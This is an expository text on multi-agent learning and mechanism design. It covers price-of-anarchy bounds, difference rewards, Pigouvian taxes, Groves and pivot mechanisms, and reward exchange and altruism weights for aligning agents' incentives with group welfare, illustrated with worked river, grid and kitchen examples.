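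The planner's result still helps us decide whether to give the agents more information, as long as we specify what the planner sees. In the earlier rescue example, better communication could raise the rescuers' average from 0 to at most 6. A planner who knew the correct door would average 10, but the rescuers would need better signals to exceed 6.

In Witsenhausen's problem, a planner who saw x_0 could leave it unchanged and estimate it perfectly, with zero cost. His nonlinear rules have a cost of 0.404, so partial observation raises the controllers' lowest achievable cost by at most that much. The best linear pair has a cost at least 0.56 higher than the nonlinear rules, and the controllers could avoid this difference without any extra information.

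### A bound on the worst equilibrium

For some Markov games, we can bound how bad an equilibrium can be without finding it. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action, though its reward may depend on everyone's states and actions. Each agent's policy uses only its own current state and the step number. The price of anarchy compares equilibria with the best joint policy of this kind.

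Let z_i be agent i's state and action at some step, and z the states and actions of all agents. If welfare is the sum of the rewards, the game is smooth with parameters λ > 0 and μ ≥ 0 when

Σ_i r_i(z*_i, z_-i) ≥ λ Σ_i r_i(z*) − μ Σ_i r_i(z)

at every step and for any two combinations z and z*. To get the left-hand side, we start from z, move one agent at a time to its part of z*, record that agent's reward, and add up the results. Smoothness means that if z* has high welfare and z does not, agents gain enough from moving alone that at least some of them want to.

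The price of anarchy is then at least λ/(1 + μ). To prove this, let π be a Nash equilibrium and π* the best joint policy, and consider two independent runs of the game, with z from a run under π and z* from a run under π*. If agent i alone switches from π_i to π*_i, its states and actions follow the same distribution as in the second run. The other agents' states and actions still follow the distribution of the first run, because agent i cannot affect their states and their policies do not respond to it. Averaging the left-hand side over both runs and adding up the steps therefore gives Σ_i J_i(π*_i, π_-i). At an equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so this sum is at most W(π). Hence

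W(π) ≥ λW(π*) − μW(π),

and rearranging gives W(π)/W(π*) ≥ λ/(1 + μ), provided W(π*) is positive. Zhang and colleagues' games have a fixed number of steps and no discounting, but multiplying each step's inequality by γ^t gives the same bound for discounted returns.

The A-or-B game satisfies the inequality with λ = 1/2 and μ = 5/2, so the bound is 1/7. This is close to the true price of anarchy, 1/6.

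The bound also covers approximate equilibria. If the amounts each agent could gain by deviating total at most ε, the guaranteed welfare falls by ε/(1 + μ).

Earlier definitions of smoothness for Markov games used long-run returns, which are hard to calculate. Zhang and colleagues' version requires checking only the rewards at each step, but it doesn't apply to the river example because the upstream user's action changes the water downstream.

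### Good stages can make a worse game

Zhang and colleagues use a three-step game with two agents and a shared reward to show that knowing the price of anarchy at each step is not enough. At step 1, each agent chooses A or B and receives no reward. Choosing A puts the agent in state X for the next two steps, and choosing B puts it in state Y. The rewards then depend only on the two agents' states.

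| Choices at step 1 | States | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | X, X | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One A, one B | X, Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both B | Y, Y | 2 | 2 | 4 |

We can first treat each of the last two steps as a separate game in which the agents choose their states. At step 2, the worst equilibrium is for each agent to choose X or Y with probability 1/2 each. Their average reward is then 1 out of a possible 2, so the price of anarchy is 1/2. At step 3, Y is always better, so the only equilibrium is the optimum and the price of anarchy is 1.

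In the whole game, suppose each agent chooses A with probability p. The other agent then expects 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from A and p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p from B. These are equal when p = 3/4, so it is a mixed equilibrium for both agents to choose A with probability 3/4. Its expected reward is 7/4, the lowest of any equilibrium. The maximum reward is 4, so the price of anarchy is 7/16, which is lower than in either stage.

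This is possible because the agents are not in equilibrium at either stage. Since the other agent is probably in X, an agent in X rather than Y gains 1 on average at step 2 and loses 1 at step 3. The two effects cancel, so neither agent has a reason to change its choice at step 1. The agents earn an average of 1.25 at step 2, more than in that stage's worst equilibrium, but only 0.5 at step 3, where the only equilibrium yields 2.

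Both reward tables satisfy the smoothness inequality with λ = μ = 1/2, so the bound still guarantees at least 1/3 of maximal welfare in the whole game.

### Learning the best equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues also give a learning algorithm for potential games with decoupled dynamics that provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) aims for the equilibrium with the highest welfare. Its agents see the state and their own actions and rewards, but not the actions or rewards of other agents.

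The agents explore in phases of many steps. At the start of each phase, every agent picks a deterministic policy at random and follows it apart from occasional random actions. At the end of the phase, each agent estimates its return and the return of its best response. If it could gain more than a set tolerance by switching, it broadcasts "discontent". Otherwise it broadcasts "content" with probability ξ^(C − J_i), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, J_i is agent i's return, and C is at least as large as any agent's return.

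For a joint policy that every agent tolerates, the probability that all n agents broadcast "content" is the product of these probabilities:

ξ^(C − J_1) × … × ξ^(C − J_n) = ξ^(nC − W).

The agents are more likely to approve a joint policy unanimously if it has higher welfare, even though each agent decides using only its own return. Each agent counts how often each of its policies was part of a unanimously approved joint policy. After enough phases, it commits to the policy with the highest count.

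In the A-or-B game with C = 10 and ξ = 0.9, the agents always approve when both choose A. When both choose B, they approve with probability 0.9^16, or about 19%, and they never approve a mismatch if their tolerance is below 2. Since they explore all four combinations equally often, A gets about five times as many approvals as B, and both agents learn to choose A.

The tolerance determines which joint policies count as equilibria. In the river example, the upstream user gains 10 by switching from careful to fast work. With a tolerance below 10, that user never approves a policy of always working carefully. With a higher tolerance, the user can approve this policy, which then has the highest welfare among the approved policies. The method therefore reaches maximal welfare in this example only if the upstream user is willing to give up 10.

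Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the expected welfare lost during learning grows only logarithmically with time, apart from a linear term from random actions during exploration. The proof assumes a single best equilibrium, a ξ small enough to distinguish it from the next best, and phases long enough for accurate estimates. The number of exploration phases in the theorem grows roughly with the square of the number of joint policies. With ten states and two actions, two agents have about a million joint policies, so the guarantee is practical only for very small games.

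Every agent must also receive every other agent's bit and follow the signalling rule. Kiremitci and colleagues note that an agent using a smaller ξ than the others gives its own return more weight in the welfare that the group maximises. Agents with different rewards may therefore have an incentive to break the rule.

Kiremitci and colleagues cite earlier methods, by Marden and colleagues and by Pradelski and Young, in which agents exchange no messages. The agents learn only from their own payoffs and favour Pareto-optimal outcomes in the long run. But these methods apply to repeated one-shot games without a changing state, and they have no upper bound on how long learning takes.

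Agents use the bits in Kiremitci and colleagues' method to choose between policies, but the bits do not carry private observations. In the coin game, before agent 2 names a side, agent 1 would need to send it a different bit that reports which side agent 1 saw. This would raise each agent's average reward from 1/2 to 1.

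## Rewards and transfers that align own payoff with welfare exactly

The upstream river user works fast because its own objective omits the 36 units that fast work costs the downstream user. A designer can change the rewards to put that loss back in. As shown earlier, an agent's own gain always equals the gain in welfare exactly when its objective has the form

W(π) − h_i(π_-i),

where agent i's policy cannot affect h_i. The constructions below differ in their choice of h_i, which determines who pays, how much they pay and what they need to know. The table applies three of them to the upstream user.

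| Upstream user's objective | Always careful | Always fast | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 20 | 30 | Own reward |
| Shared reward | 60 | 34 | Everyone's rewards |
| Marginal contribution, measured against careful work | 0 | −26 | Everyone's rewards, now and under careful work |
| Own reward minus a tax of 3.6 per step of fast work | 20 | −6 | The harm from fast work |

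With any of the three, switching to fast work lowers the user's objective by 26, which is also the loss in welfare.

### A shared reward

The simplest choice is h_i = 0. Every agent then receives the total reward Σ_j r_j,t at each step, so its objective is W and the two gains are equal.

The main drawback is that an agent can learn little about its own contribution from the total. Suppose an agent's better action adds 1 to the total, while 99 other agents each add a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The total then has noise with a standard deviation of about 10. To estimate the benefit of the better action with a standard error of 0.5, the agent must try each action about 800 times. If its reward excluded the other agents' contributions, one try of each would be enough. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this poor "learnability", and adds that a shared reward often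 requires centralised communication.

### Marginal-contribution rewards

The marginal-contribution reward compares welfare with what it would have been if agent i had followed some fixed default policy:

D_i(π) = W(π) − W(default_i, π_-i).

The second term doesn't contain π_i, so when agent i changes its policy, D_i changes by exactly ΔW. Machine-learning researchers call D_i the difference reward, and Garrido-Merchán credits it to Wolpert and Tumer. It was earlier called "wonderful life utility" because one version compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed".

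*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out that the incentives are the same whatever the default. If the default on the river is fast work, careful work scores 26 and fast work 0, but the difference is still 26. The default does affect how noisy the reward is. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* finds that, under some approximations, comparing an agent's action with its average action gives the clearest signal of any reward of this form. A fixed default is easier to evaluate than the average action, and the resulting reward is usually still much easier to learn from than a shared one. Some noise generally has to remain, because an aligned reward must follow W, which also depends on what the other agents do.

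In a Markov game, the correct comparison needs the rewards from a whole run in which the agent follows its default, and usually only a simulator or a good model can supply them. Replacing only the agent's current action with the default and comparing total rewards at that step misses later effects. On the river, this gives fast work a score of 3 − 2 = 1, because the water downstream is the same in both cases until the next step. An upstream user trained on this score would always work fast.

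Marginal contributions also need not add up to the total reward. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents produce 14 together. Removing either the first or the second agent would reduce the total to 8, and removing only the third would reduce it to 11. Their marginal contributions are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join, gives 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67. These values add up to 14 but no longer align incentives. If joining costs the third agent 2.8, its joining raises welfare by 0.2, but a payment of 2.67 doesn't cover its cost.

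### Three rewards in a covering game

Zhang and colleagues compare reward designs in a game where agents move around a grid and cover the cells near them. Welfare at each step is the total value of the cells that at least one agent covers.

| Reward | What an agent receives at each step | Guaranteed share of maximal welfare at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Identical interest | The value of all covered cells | 1/2 |
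| Marginal contribution | The value of the cells that only it covers | 1/2 |
| Utility sharing | A share of the value of each cell it covers | 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63 |

Here we can safely calculate the marginal contribution one step at a time, because an agent's moves don't affect the other agents' positions or policies. The identical-interest and marginal-contribution rewards have the same equilibria. Under utility sharing, an agent receives the full value of a cell it covers alone, about 42% of that value if two agents cover the cell, and about 25% if three do.

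Utility sharing has the best guarantee, even though it is the only reward that is not exactly aligned with welfare. For example, suppose cells A and B are each worth 1, and agent 1 can cover either, while agent 2 can cover only A or an empty cell. Under either of the two aligned rewards, the agents can settle in an equilibrium where agent 1 covers A and agent 2 covers the empty cell, because neither can raise welfare alone. Welfare is then 1 out of a possible 2. Under utility sharing, agent 2 gains 0.42 by moving to A, and agent 1 then does better at B, so they reach the optimum.

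Under utility sharing, the best joint policy may also not be an equilibrium. If agent 2 always covers A and agent 1 chooses between A and a cell worth 0.3, agent 1 prefers to share A for 0.42, so welfare is 1 instead of 1.3. The higher guarantee concerns welfare at the worst equilibrium and does not ensure that the optimum is stable.

Zhang and colleagues simulated three agents on a 7-by-7 grid with treasure in three corners. Under all three rewards, the agents came close to an equilibrium and reached welfare of around 50, compared with about 70 at the optimum. The simulation gives no reason to prefer one reward over another.

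### Pigouvian taxes

A Pigouvian tax charges an agent for the harm it causes others. On the river, one step of fast work causes a discounted harm of 3.6. A tax of that amount lowers the reward for fast work from 3 to −0.6, below the reward of 2 for careful work.

To define the tax for any Markov game, let H_t be the other agents' expected discounted rewards from step t onwards if agent i follows its default policy from then on. If agent i takes action a_t instead, and returns to the default afterwards, they expect r_-i,t + γH_{t+1}, where r_-i,t is their total reward at step t. The tax is the difference:

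tax_t = H_t − E[r_-i,t + γH_{t+1} | a_t].

In the sum of discounted taxes over the whole run, every H_t after the first cancels, leaving the others' expected return under the default minus their expected return under agent i's actual policy. Subtracting this total from J_i gives W(π) minus a term that agent i cannot affect, so any gain in agent i's payoff after tax equals the gain in welfare. When the tax is negative, agent i receives a subsidy for helping others.

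The authority that sets the tax doesn't need to know what the agent gains from the harmful action. If fast work earned 6 instead of 3, the upstream user would keep 2.4 after tax and would choose fast work. This would raise welfare, because the extra reward of 4 exceeds the harm of 3.6, and a ban would prevent that gain. A tax of only 2 would be enough on the original river, but if fast work earned 5, the user would choose it under that tax even though it lowered welfare by 0.6 per step.

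The correct tax may depend on what everyone else does. Garrido-Merchán describes Pigou's road network, in which drivers choose between a road that always takes, say, one hour and a road that takes x hours when a fraction x of them use it. Without a toll, everyone takes the second road and the average journey takes an hour. If half of them took each road, the average would be 45 minutes. An extra driver's harm to the others on the second road is proportional to x, so the toll is x. Travel time plus toll is then 2x on that road and 1 on the other, so drivers split evenly.

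Potential-based shaping, which designers often use to speed up learning, changes rewards but leaves incentives exactly as they were. It adds γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to an agent's reward when the state changes from s to s′, for some function Ψ. For example, if Ψ is 4 for clean water and 0 for dirty water, the upstream user's additions sum to −4 whether it works carefully or fast. Garrido-Merchán cites a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that such additions never change the set of Nash equilibria.

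### When nobody can see the harm

Under partial observation, the authority may not be able to see how the upstream user works. If it can test the water downstream, it can wait one step and charge 4 whenever the water is dirty. The upstream user discounts this charge to 3.6, so the incentive is the same.

Suppose instead that there are two upstream users and either can dirty the water alone. A test then doesn't reveal who is responsible, but the authority can charge both of them 4. Each then faces the whole downstream loss and has aligned incentives, although the authority collects 8 for a harm of 4. (If both work fast, neither can clean the water alone, so this remains an equilibrium.)

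An estimate of the harm is often good enough. With one upstream user, any tax above 1 leads to careful work, so the authority could underestimate the harm by up to 2.6 per step without changing the outcome. If it cannot estimate the harm, it can ask the agents, but they may have reasons to lie.

### Groves payments and the dynamic pivot mechanism

Groves payments remove those reasons. Yoon (2020), in *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, describes the version for a Markov decision process. At each step, every agent reports its private information θ_i to a centre. The centre then takes the action that maximises expected welfare according to the reports. Over the whole run, agent i pays

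Z_i(θ) = Φ_i(θ_-i) − V_-i(θ),

where V_-i is the expected discounted total of the other agents' rewards and Φ_i does not depend on agent i's information. Agent i's own rewards minus this payment come to W(θ) − Φ_i(θ_-i).

To prove that telling the truth is best, suppose the others are truthful and agent i considers lying once. Its lie affects its payoff only by changing the centre's action. The agent receives the true welfare minus a term it cannot change, and the centre maximises welfare when reports are truthful, so the lie cannot help. If no single lie helps, no series of lies does either, because rewards are bounded and discounted. The result holds whatever the others' private information is, provided they report it truthfully.

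When Φ_i = 0, every agent receives the whole of welfare, as with a shared reward. In *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010), Φ_i is the most the other agents could achieve together if the centre ignored agent i's interests, so each agent receives its marginal contribution to welfare.

In one example, a river manager decides how the upstream user works. Only the upstream user knows that fast work raises its reward by 1 per step, and only the downstream user knows that fast work lowers its own by 3.6. If both tell the truth, the manager orders careful work. The downstream user pays 1 per step, because the manager would have allowed fast work if the downstream user were absent. The upstream user pays nothing, because the manager would have made the same choice in its absence. Over the whole run, the upstream user gets 20, the downstream user gets 40 − 10 = 30, and the manager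 collects 10.

If the upstream user claimed to gain 5 from fast work, the manager would allow it but charge 3.6, so the user would lose 2.6 per step. If the downstream user claimed to lose only 0.5, it would save its payment of 1 but lose 3.6.

The centre must know how the state changes, and it must solve one planning problem for the whole group and, for each agent, another that leaves that agent out. In the basic version, the centre also takes the actions. *Efficient Teamwork* extends the pivot mechanism to agents who also make private decisions, and shows that honest reports and socially optimal decisions form an equilibrium.

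These mechanisms assume private values: each agent's reward depends only on the centre's action and that agent's own information. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) tries to remove this limit. The assumption fails in the earlier signalling example, because the downstream user's reward depends on whether the water is clean, which only the upstream user can see. If the upstream user reports clean water, the centre tells the downstream user to draw some, values this at 4 and pays the upstream user 4, so the upstream user would always report clean water. Paying the upstream user the downstream user's actual reward would solve this, but the centre would have to observe that reward or rely on another report.

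### A principal that learns what to pay

A principal can also learn by experiment what an agent will accept. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a Markov decision process in which one agent controls the actions and a principal offers a payment for each action. If the agent takes action a in state s, it receives r_a(s, a) plus the payment and the principal receives r_p(s, a) minus the payment, so the payments cancel in W.

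The smallest payment that makes the agent willing to take action a in state s is

τ*_s(a) = max_a′ Q_a(s, a′) − Q_a(s, a),

where Q_a is the agent's optimal action value without payments. If the downstream river user is the principal, this is 1 for careful work and 0 for fast work.

In the first phase of Helou's method, the principal estimates these payments by binary search. It offers a fixed payment for an action during a batch of episodes, checks how often the agent takes that action, and halves the range of possible values. In the second phase, the principal offers the estimated payment for whichever action it wants and uses a standard learning algorithm to maximise its reward net of payments.

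This second phase also maximises welfare. Let V_a(s) be the agent's best value from state s without payments. Then τ*_s(a) = V_a(s) − Q_a(s, a), where Q_a(s, a) is r_a plus the expected V_a of the next state. The principal's net reward is therefore r_p + r_a plus that expected value, minus V_a(s). Over an episode the V_a terms cancel, except the starting value, which the principal cannot change. On the river, the upstream user keeps the 30 it could get alone, and the downstream user gets 40 − 10 = 30.

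Helou's theorem is about welfare regret, the total shortfall from maximal welfare over T episodes. If the agent's own regret grows no faster than T^κ with κ below 1, and exploration visits every state often enough, then welfare regret grows like T^α + T^γ + T^κ, apart from logarithmic factors. Here α describes the length of the batches, and γ, which is not a discount factor, describes the regret of the principal's algorithm. All three exponents are below 1, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero, though this can be slow. If the largest exponent is 0.75, cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many episodes.

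The theorem's condition on the agent seems too weak, because it compares the agent with the policy that is best under the agent's own rewards, before any payments. An upstream user who always works fast meets this condition however much the downstream user offers for careful work. The proof needs an agent that does nearly as well as the best response to the payments. The proof also undercounts mistakes by an agent that is almost indifferent. If a wrong choice lowers the agent's payoff by only T^−β, regret of T^κ allows about T^(κ+β) wrong choices, but the proof accounts for only T^κ. The batches would probably have to be longer than the theorem requires.

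In Helou's simulation, a learning agent moves towards a goal and can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that reduces pollution. Without payments, it mostly went fast. A fixed subsidy for the detour, set in advance to cover the agent's cost, raised average welfare and lowered pollution. This is evidence that a well-chosen subsidy works on a learning agent. Because the subsidy was fixed in advance, the simulation does not test the two-phase method or show that a principal can find the right subsidy.

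### Payments that do not balance

If the agents are programs in training, a designer can write any numbers into their reward functions, so payments don't need to balance. If the payments are in money or something else of value, someone has to cover any deficit. In the earlier example of three people who must work together to move a piano, each person's marginal contribution is the whole reward, so paying all three that amount costs three times what the move is worth.

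Transfers are easier to balance when agents' effects on one another are additive. On the circular canal, each user can pay the other 3.6 for every step that it works fast itself. The payments sum to zero across the users, and switching to fast work then lowers a user's own return by 26, which equals the loss in welfare.

A surplus can also cause problems. In the river example, the manager collects 1 per step from the downstream user, an amount that depends on the upstream user's report. If the manager passed this money on to the upstream user, that user could claim a gain of 3.5 and receive 3.5 per step. The manager has to keep the money or give it to someone else so that both users report truthfully.

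*Dynamic mechanism design* (Yoon, 2021) shows how the pivot mechanism can run a deficit when a buyer and a seller can trade one item per period. Each has a private valuation, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and they trade when the buyer's valuation is higher. The buyer then pays the seller's valuation and the seller receives the buyer's, so the average deficit is 1/6 per period.

Entry fees can cover this deficit if valuations are redrawn each period. With two periods and no discounting, each trader expects to gain 1/6 in the second period, whatever their valuation in the first. Each will therefore pay a fee of 1/6, and the two fees cover the expected deficit of 1/3. If valuations never change, a seller who values the item at 1 and a buyer who values it at 0 know that they will never trade, so neither will pay a fee.

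Yoon also considers valuations of 0 or 1 that stay the same from one period to the next with probability α. With two periods, fees can cover the deficit only if α is at most 1/2. The limit is higher when traders are patient and trade continues for longer. If trade continues forever with a discount factor of 0.9, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.94, because even a trader who starts with the worst valuation expects many later chances to trade.

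### Agents who refuse to take part

An agent may prefer to stay outside a scheme that raises total welfare. In Bergemann and Välimäki's mechanism, every agent is willing to take part after every history, but only relative to an outside option, which *Efficient Teamwork* and Yoon's trading example both set at zero. The upstream river user gets 20 under the pivot mechanism, but 30 if it can ignore the manager and keep working fast. A tax has the same problem unless the authority can enforce it. On Pigou's roads, every driver still bears a total cost of 1 in time and money after the toll, so drivers benefit only if they get the revenue back.

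Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, use the stricter test. A regulator moves money between agents in payments that add up to zero, and every agent must end up at least as well off as at a baseline, such as the equilibrium without the regulator. On the river, the downstream user could pay the upstream user between 1 and 3.6 per step for careful work. Any payment in this range leaves both at least as well off as with their original payoffs of 30 and 4, and welfare reaches its maximum of 60.

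This is possible because the regulator maximises the unweighted sum of returns, and payments can divide a larger sum in any way. Yan and colleagues find that with a weighted sum, giving priority to one agent can make it impossible to benefit anyone. This can happen in the river example. If the upstream user's return counts four times as much as the downstream user's, fast work scores 4 × 30 + 4 = 124 and careful work scores 4 × 20 + 40 = 120. The regulator therefore chooses fast work, which leaves only the original total of 34 to divide, so no balanced payment can make one user better off without making the other worse off. Under careful work with a payment of 3 per step, the upstream user would have had 50 instead of 30.

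## Partial corrections tested on learning agents

The aligned rewards and payments described above add an agent's full effect on others to its objective. In the river example, a smaller correction is enough. Always working fast gains the upstream user 10 and reduces the downstream user's return by 36, so the upstream user prefers careful work if it gives that return more than 10/36, or about 28%, of the weight it gives its own.

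### Reward exchange

Willis and colleagues set this weight through reward exchange, their rule from earlier in which each agent keeps a share s of its own return and gives the rest to the others. Agent i then maximises

J′_i = sJ_i + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} J_j.

Every agent is selfish when s = 1. When s = 1/n, every return has weight 1/n, so J′_i = W/n and each agent maximises welfare.

In the river example, careful work gives the upstream user 20s + 40(1 − s) after the exchange, and fast work gives 30s + 4(1 − s). Careful work is better for the upstream user if 36(1 − s) > 10s, or s < 36/46 ≈ 0.78. The upstream user can therefore keep over three quarters of its return and still choose the best policy for the group, although its objective matches welfare only at s = 1/2.

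A share above 1/n corrects only the larger harms. With s = 0.75 and two agents, an agent's own gains count three times as much as the other's losses. If fast work reduced the downstream user's reward by 20 instead of 36, the upstream user would gain 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 by working fast, and welfare would fall by 10.

An agent may also refuse an exchange that would make it behave well. With s = 0.75, the upstream user works carefully and gets 25, but it would get 30 without the exchange. It has reason to object whenever s is above 1/2. On the circular canal, the threshold for careful work is also 0.78, but both users benefit from agreeing because each gets 60 instead of 34.

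The self-interest level of a social dilemma is the largest share s of their own returns that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate, whatever the others do. Willis and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which n players each have $1 and can pay any part of it into a fund, which multiplies the money by k and divides it equally. Paying in is worthwhile when s is below k/n. Suppose there are four players, and the fund triples each player's first 50 cents but only doubles the rest. Players who keep more than 75% of their returns contribute nothing, those who keep between 50% and 75% contribute 50 cents, and those who keep less than 50% contribute the whole dollar.

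The level depends on the size of the group. If the fund doubles all contributions, four players can each keep up to half of their returns, but a hundred players can each keep only 2%. Even at 2%, each player still values a dollar of its own about twice as much as a dollar of any other player's, because the other 98% of its returns is split among the 99 others.

### Estimating the level by training

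Nobody can calculate the self-interest level directly in a video game with seven players, so Willis and colleagues estimate it by training agents with different values of s. They treat agents trained with s = 1/n as fully cooperative, then look for the largest s that leads to about the same welfare.

The training curriculum starts with a single agent in the game and adds the others one at a time, all of them selfish. The agents learn how the game works and develop selfish policies. Willis and colleagues then lower s in nine steps and continue training at each one. If agents that begin with selfish policies still end up cooperating, they would probably do so from other starting points too.

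Every agent has its own neural network and learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method. Each stage lasts 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and the researchers ran the whole procedure with five random seeds. Two of the games, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, are seven-player versions of the apple games from earlier sections. The table gives the mean total reward at the end of training, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

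| Share kept | Weight of own reward relative to one other agent's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | **540** (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 (48) | **4,613** (439) |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 1.33 | – | 4,313 (504) |

In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents left enough apples to grow back, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. Each agent gets the whole benefit of an apple it picks but bears only a fraction of the lost regrowth, and that fraction shrinks as the group grows. With seven agents, total reward recovered in all five runs once the share of its own reward that each agent kept fell to 0.29, so the estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33.

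The estimate for Clean Up is between 0.25 and 0.29. It comes from a statistical test that rejects a share if its mean is worse than the best mean at p < 0.1. A share of 0.29 had p = 0.06, so the more common cut-off of 0.05 would raise the estimate to between 0.29 and 0.33.

In one recorded run of Clean Up, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full time and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of the other agents' rewards.

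### A game where selfishness was not the problem

In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms of four colours. A red one gives its eater a reward of 1, a green one gives 2 shared among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 shared among the other four. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

Reward exchange slightly lowered the total reward. Willis and colleagues found that, despite the apparent conflict between red mushrooms and the common good, green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent. An agent that eats a green mushroom gets only 0.4 at first, compared with 1 for a red one, but more green mushrooms then grow, and the agent also gets 0.4 whenever another agent eats one of those.

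Agents that began training in a full group missed this because the later rewards arrive many steps after the choice that led to them. They ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that followed the curriculum found the green ones, probably because a green mushroom gives the eater a reward of 2 when it plays alone and 1 with two players. Low welfare among selfish learners is therefore not enough to show that their incentives conflict with the group's, since these agents were also failing to pursue their own interests.

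Willis and colleagues checked which games are social dilemmas by playing 225 episodes with each possible mix of cooperating and defecting policies. Commons Harvest and Clean Up met their definition of a social dilemma, but Externality Mushrooms did not, because its welfare was highest with one defector.

### What the estimates measure

A self-interest level estimated this way depends on the training method as well as the game, because the benchmark is the best total that the trained agents reached, which may be far below maximal welfare. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a team reward collected less than a single agent did alone, so all seven would have been better off if six had stayed out of the way and let one harvest.

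The design also makes it hard to separate the effects of a lower share and longer training, since agents reach s = 0.29 only after training at every higher value. Willis and colleagues trained some new groups without the curriculum, starting from policies that agents had learned alone. Selfish agents again failed to cooperate, which suggests that extra training is not the whole explanation. But agents with a share slightly above the estimated level did learn to cooperate, though more slowly, so the estimate is cautious for groups that start out selfish.

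With five seeds, the test can easily miss a real difference and so accept a share that is too high. The estimates are also weak evidence about agents that learn in other ways. The language models in *OpenSocialJax*, for example, cooperated or defected because the researchers told them to, so their scores don't show how much weight such agents would need to place on others.

In both dilemmas, the groups trained at the estimated level did better than those trained on a full team reward. If agents could optimise perfectly, a team reward would do at least as well. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger personal stake makes it easier for an agent to learn what its own actions achieve.

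An experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, suggests the same conclusion. Two players each choose a contribution a_i between 0 and 1, and player i receives 1 − a_i + 0.75(a_1 + a_2). Each unit contributed lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.25 and raises the other player's by 0.75, so welfare is 2 if both contribute nothing and 3 if both contribute everything.

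| What each player follows | Mean welfare over 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Own objective | 2.316 |
| Collective objective | 2.814 |
| Collective objective with the adjustment | **2.903** |

The adjustment adds two terms to the gradient of the collective objective: each player's own gradient, and a correction for the objective's curvature that is meant to steer learning towards stable optima and away from unstable points. Players who followed only the collective objective had an incentive to contribute everything, so welfare fell short of 3 because of training. The selfish players hadn't reached their equilibrium either, where they would contribute nothing and welfare would be 2.

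### Altruism weights

Instead of exchanging rewards, we can simply add the others' rewards to an agent's objective. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give agent i the reward

r_i + (λ_i/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j,

where λ_i is its altruism level. At λ_i = 0 the agent is selfish, and at λ_i = n − 1 it maximises the group's total. If all agents have λ_i = −1, the game becomes zero-sum.

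Dividing J′_i by s shows that reward exchange gives the same incentives as an altruism level of (1 − s)/s. The upstream river user needs a level above 0.28. Willis and colleagues' estimates correspond to levels of about 2.4 in Commons Harvest and 3 in Clean Up, where a level of 6 would reproduce welfare. But altruism weights inflate the agents' recorded rewards. If every agent has the same level λ, the modified rewards add up to 1 + λ times the original total, whereas reward exchange leaves the total unchanged.

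An altruistic agent also needs to know what the others want, and Villin and Dimitrakakis study how to infer this from behaviour. If the upstream user works carefully, it may enjoy careful work or care about its neighbour, and we may not be able to tell which by watching these two users alone. If it also works carefully beside a neighbour who has no use for clean water, it probably enjoys careful work. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups is enough to recover its altruism level exactly and its rewards up to a constant, if agents' altruism does not depend on their partners.

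The test used a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs work at a time. One chef likes delivering dishes, one likes cooking, and one likes both. All three were slightly hostile to their partners, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Each method inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recorded sequences of play. An AI partner then replaced one chef and used the inferred rewards, with its altruism level set between −8 and 8.

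The researchers compared the remaining chef's return with what it would have been if the AI had known the true rewards. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error was 0.025 when the method had seen all three pairs of chefs and 0.33 when it had seen only one. An existing method, also limited to one pair, had an error of 0.45. With that method, raising the AI's altruism level did not help the chef and sometimes made the chef worse off, because the AI was giving more weight to the wrong reward.

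### Inequity aversion

Altruism weights and reward exchange both include W as a special case. Inequity aversion doesn't, because its penalties depend on the gaps between agents' rewards. The one-step formula from earlier has a term for envy, with strength α, and one for guilt, with strength β. In a Markov game, agents often collect rewards at different steps, so comparing them step by step would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

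e_i,t = d·e_i,t−1 + r_i,t,

where d is a decay factor between 0 and 1. Agent i learns from its reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, which now depend on the gaps between these totals. Every agent can see everyone's running total.

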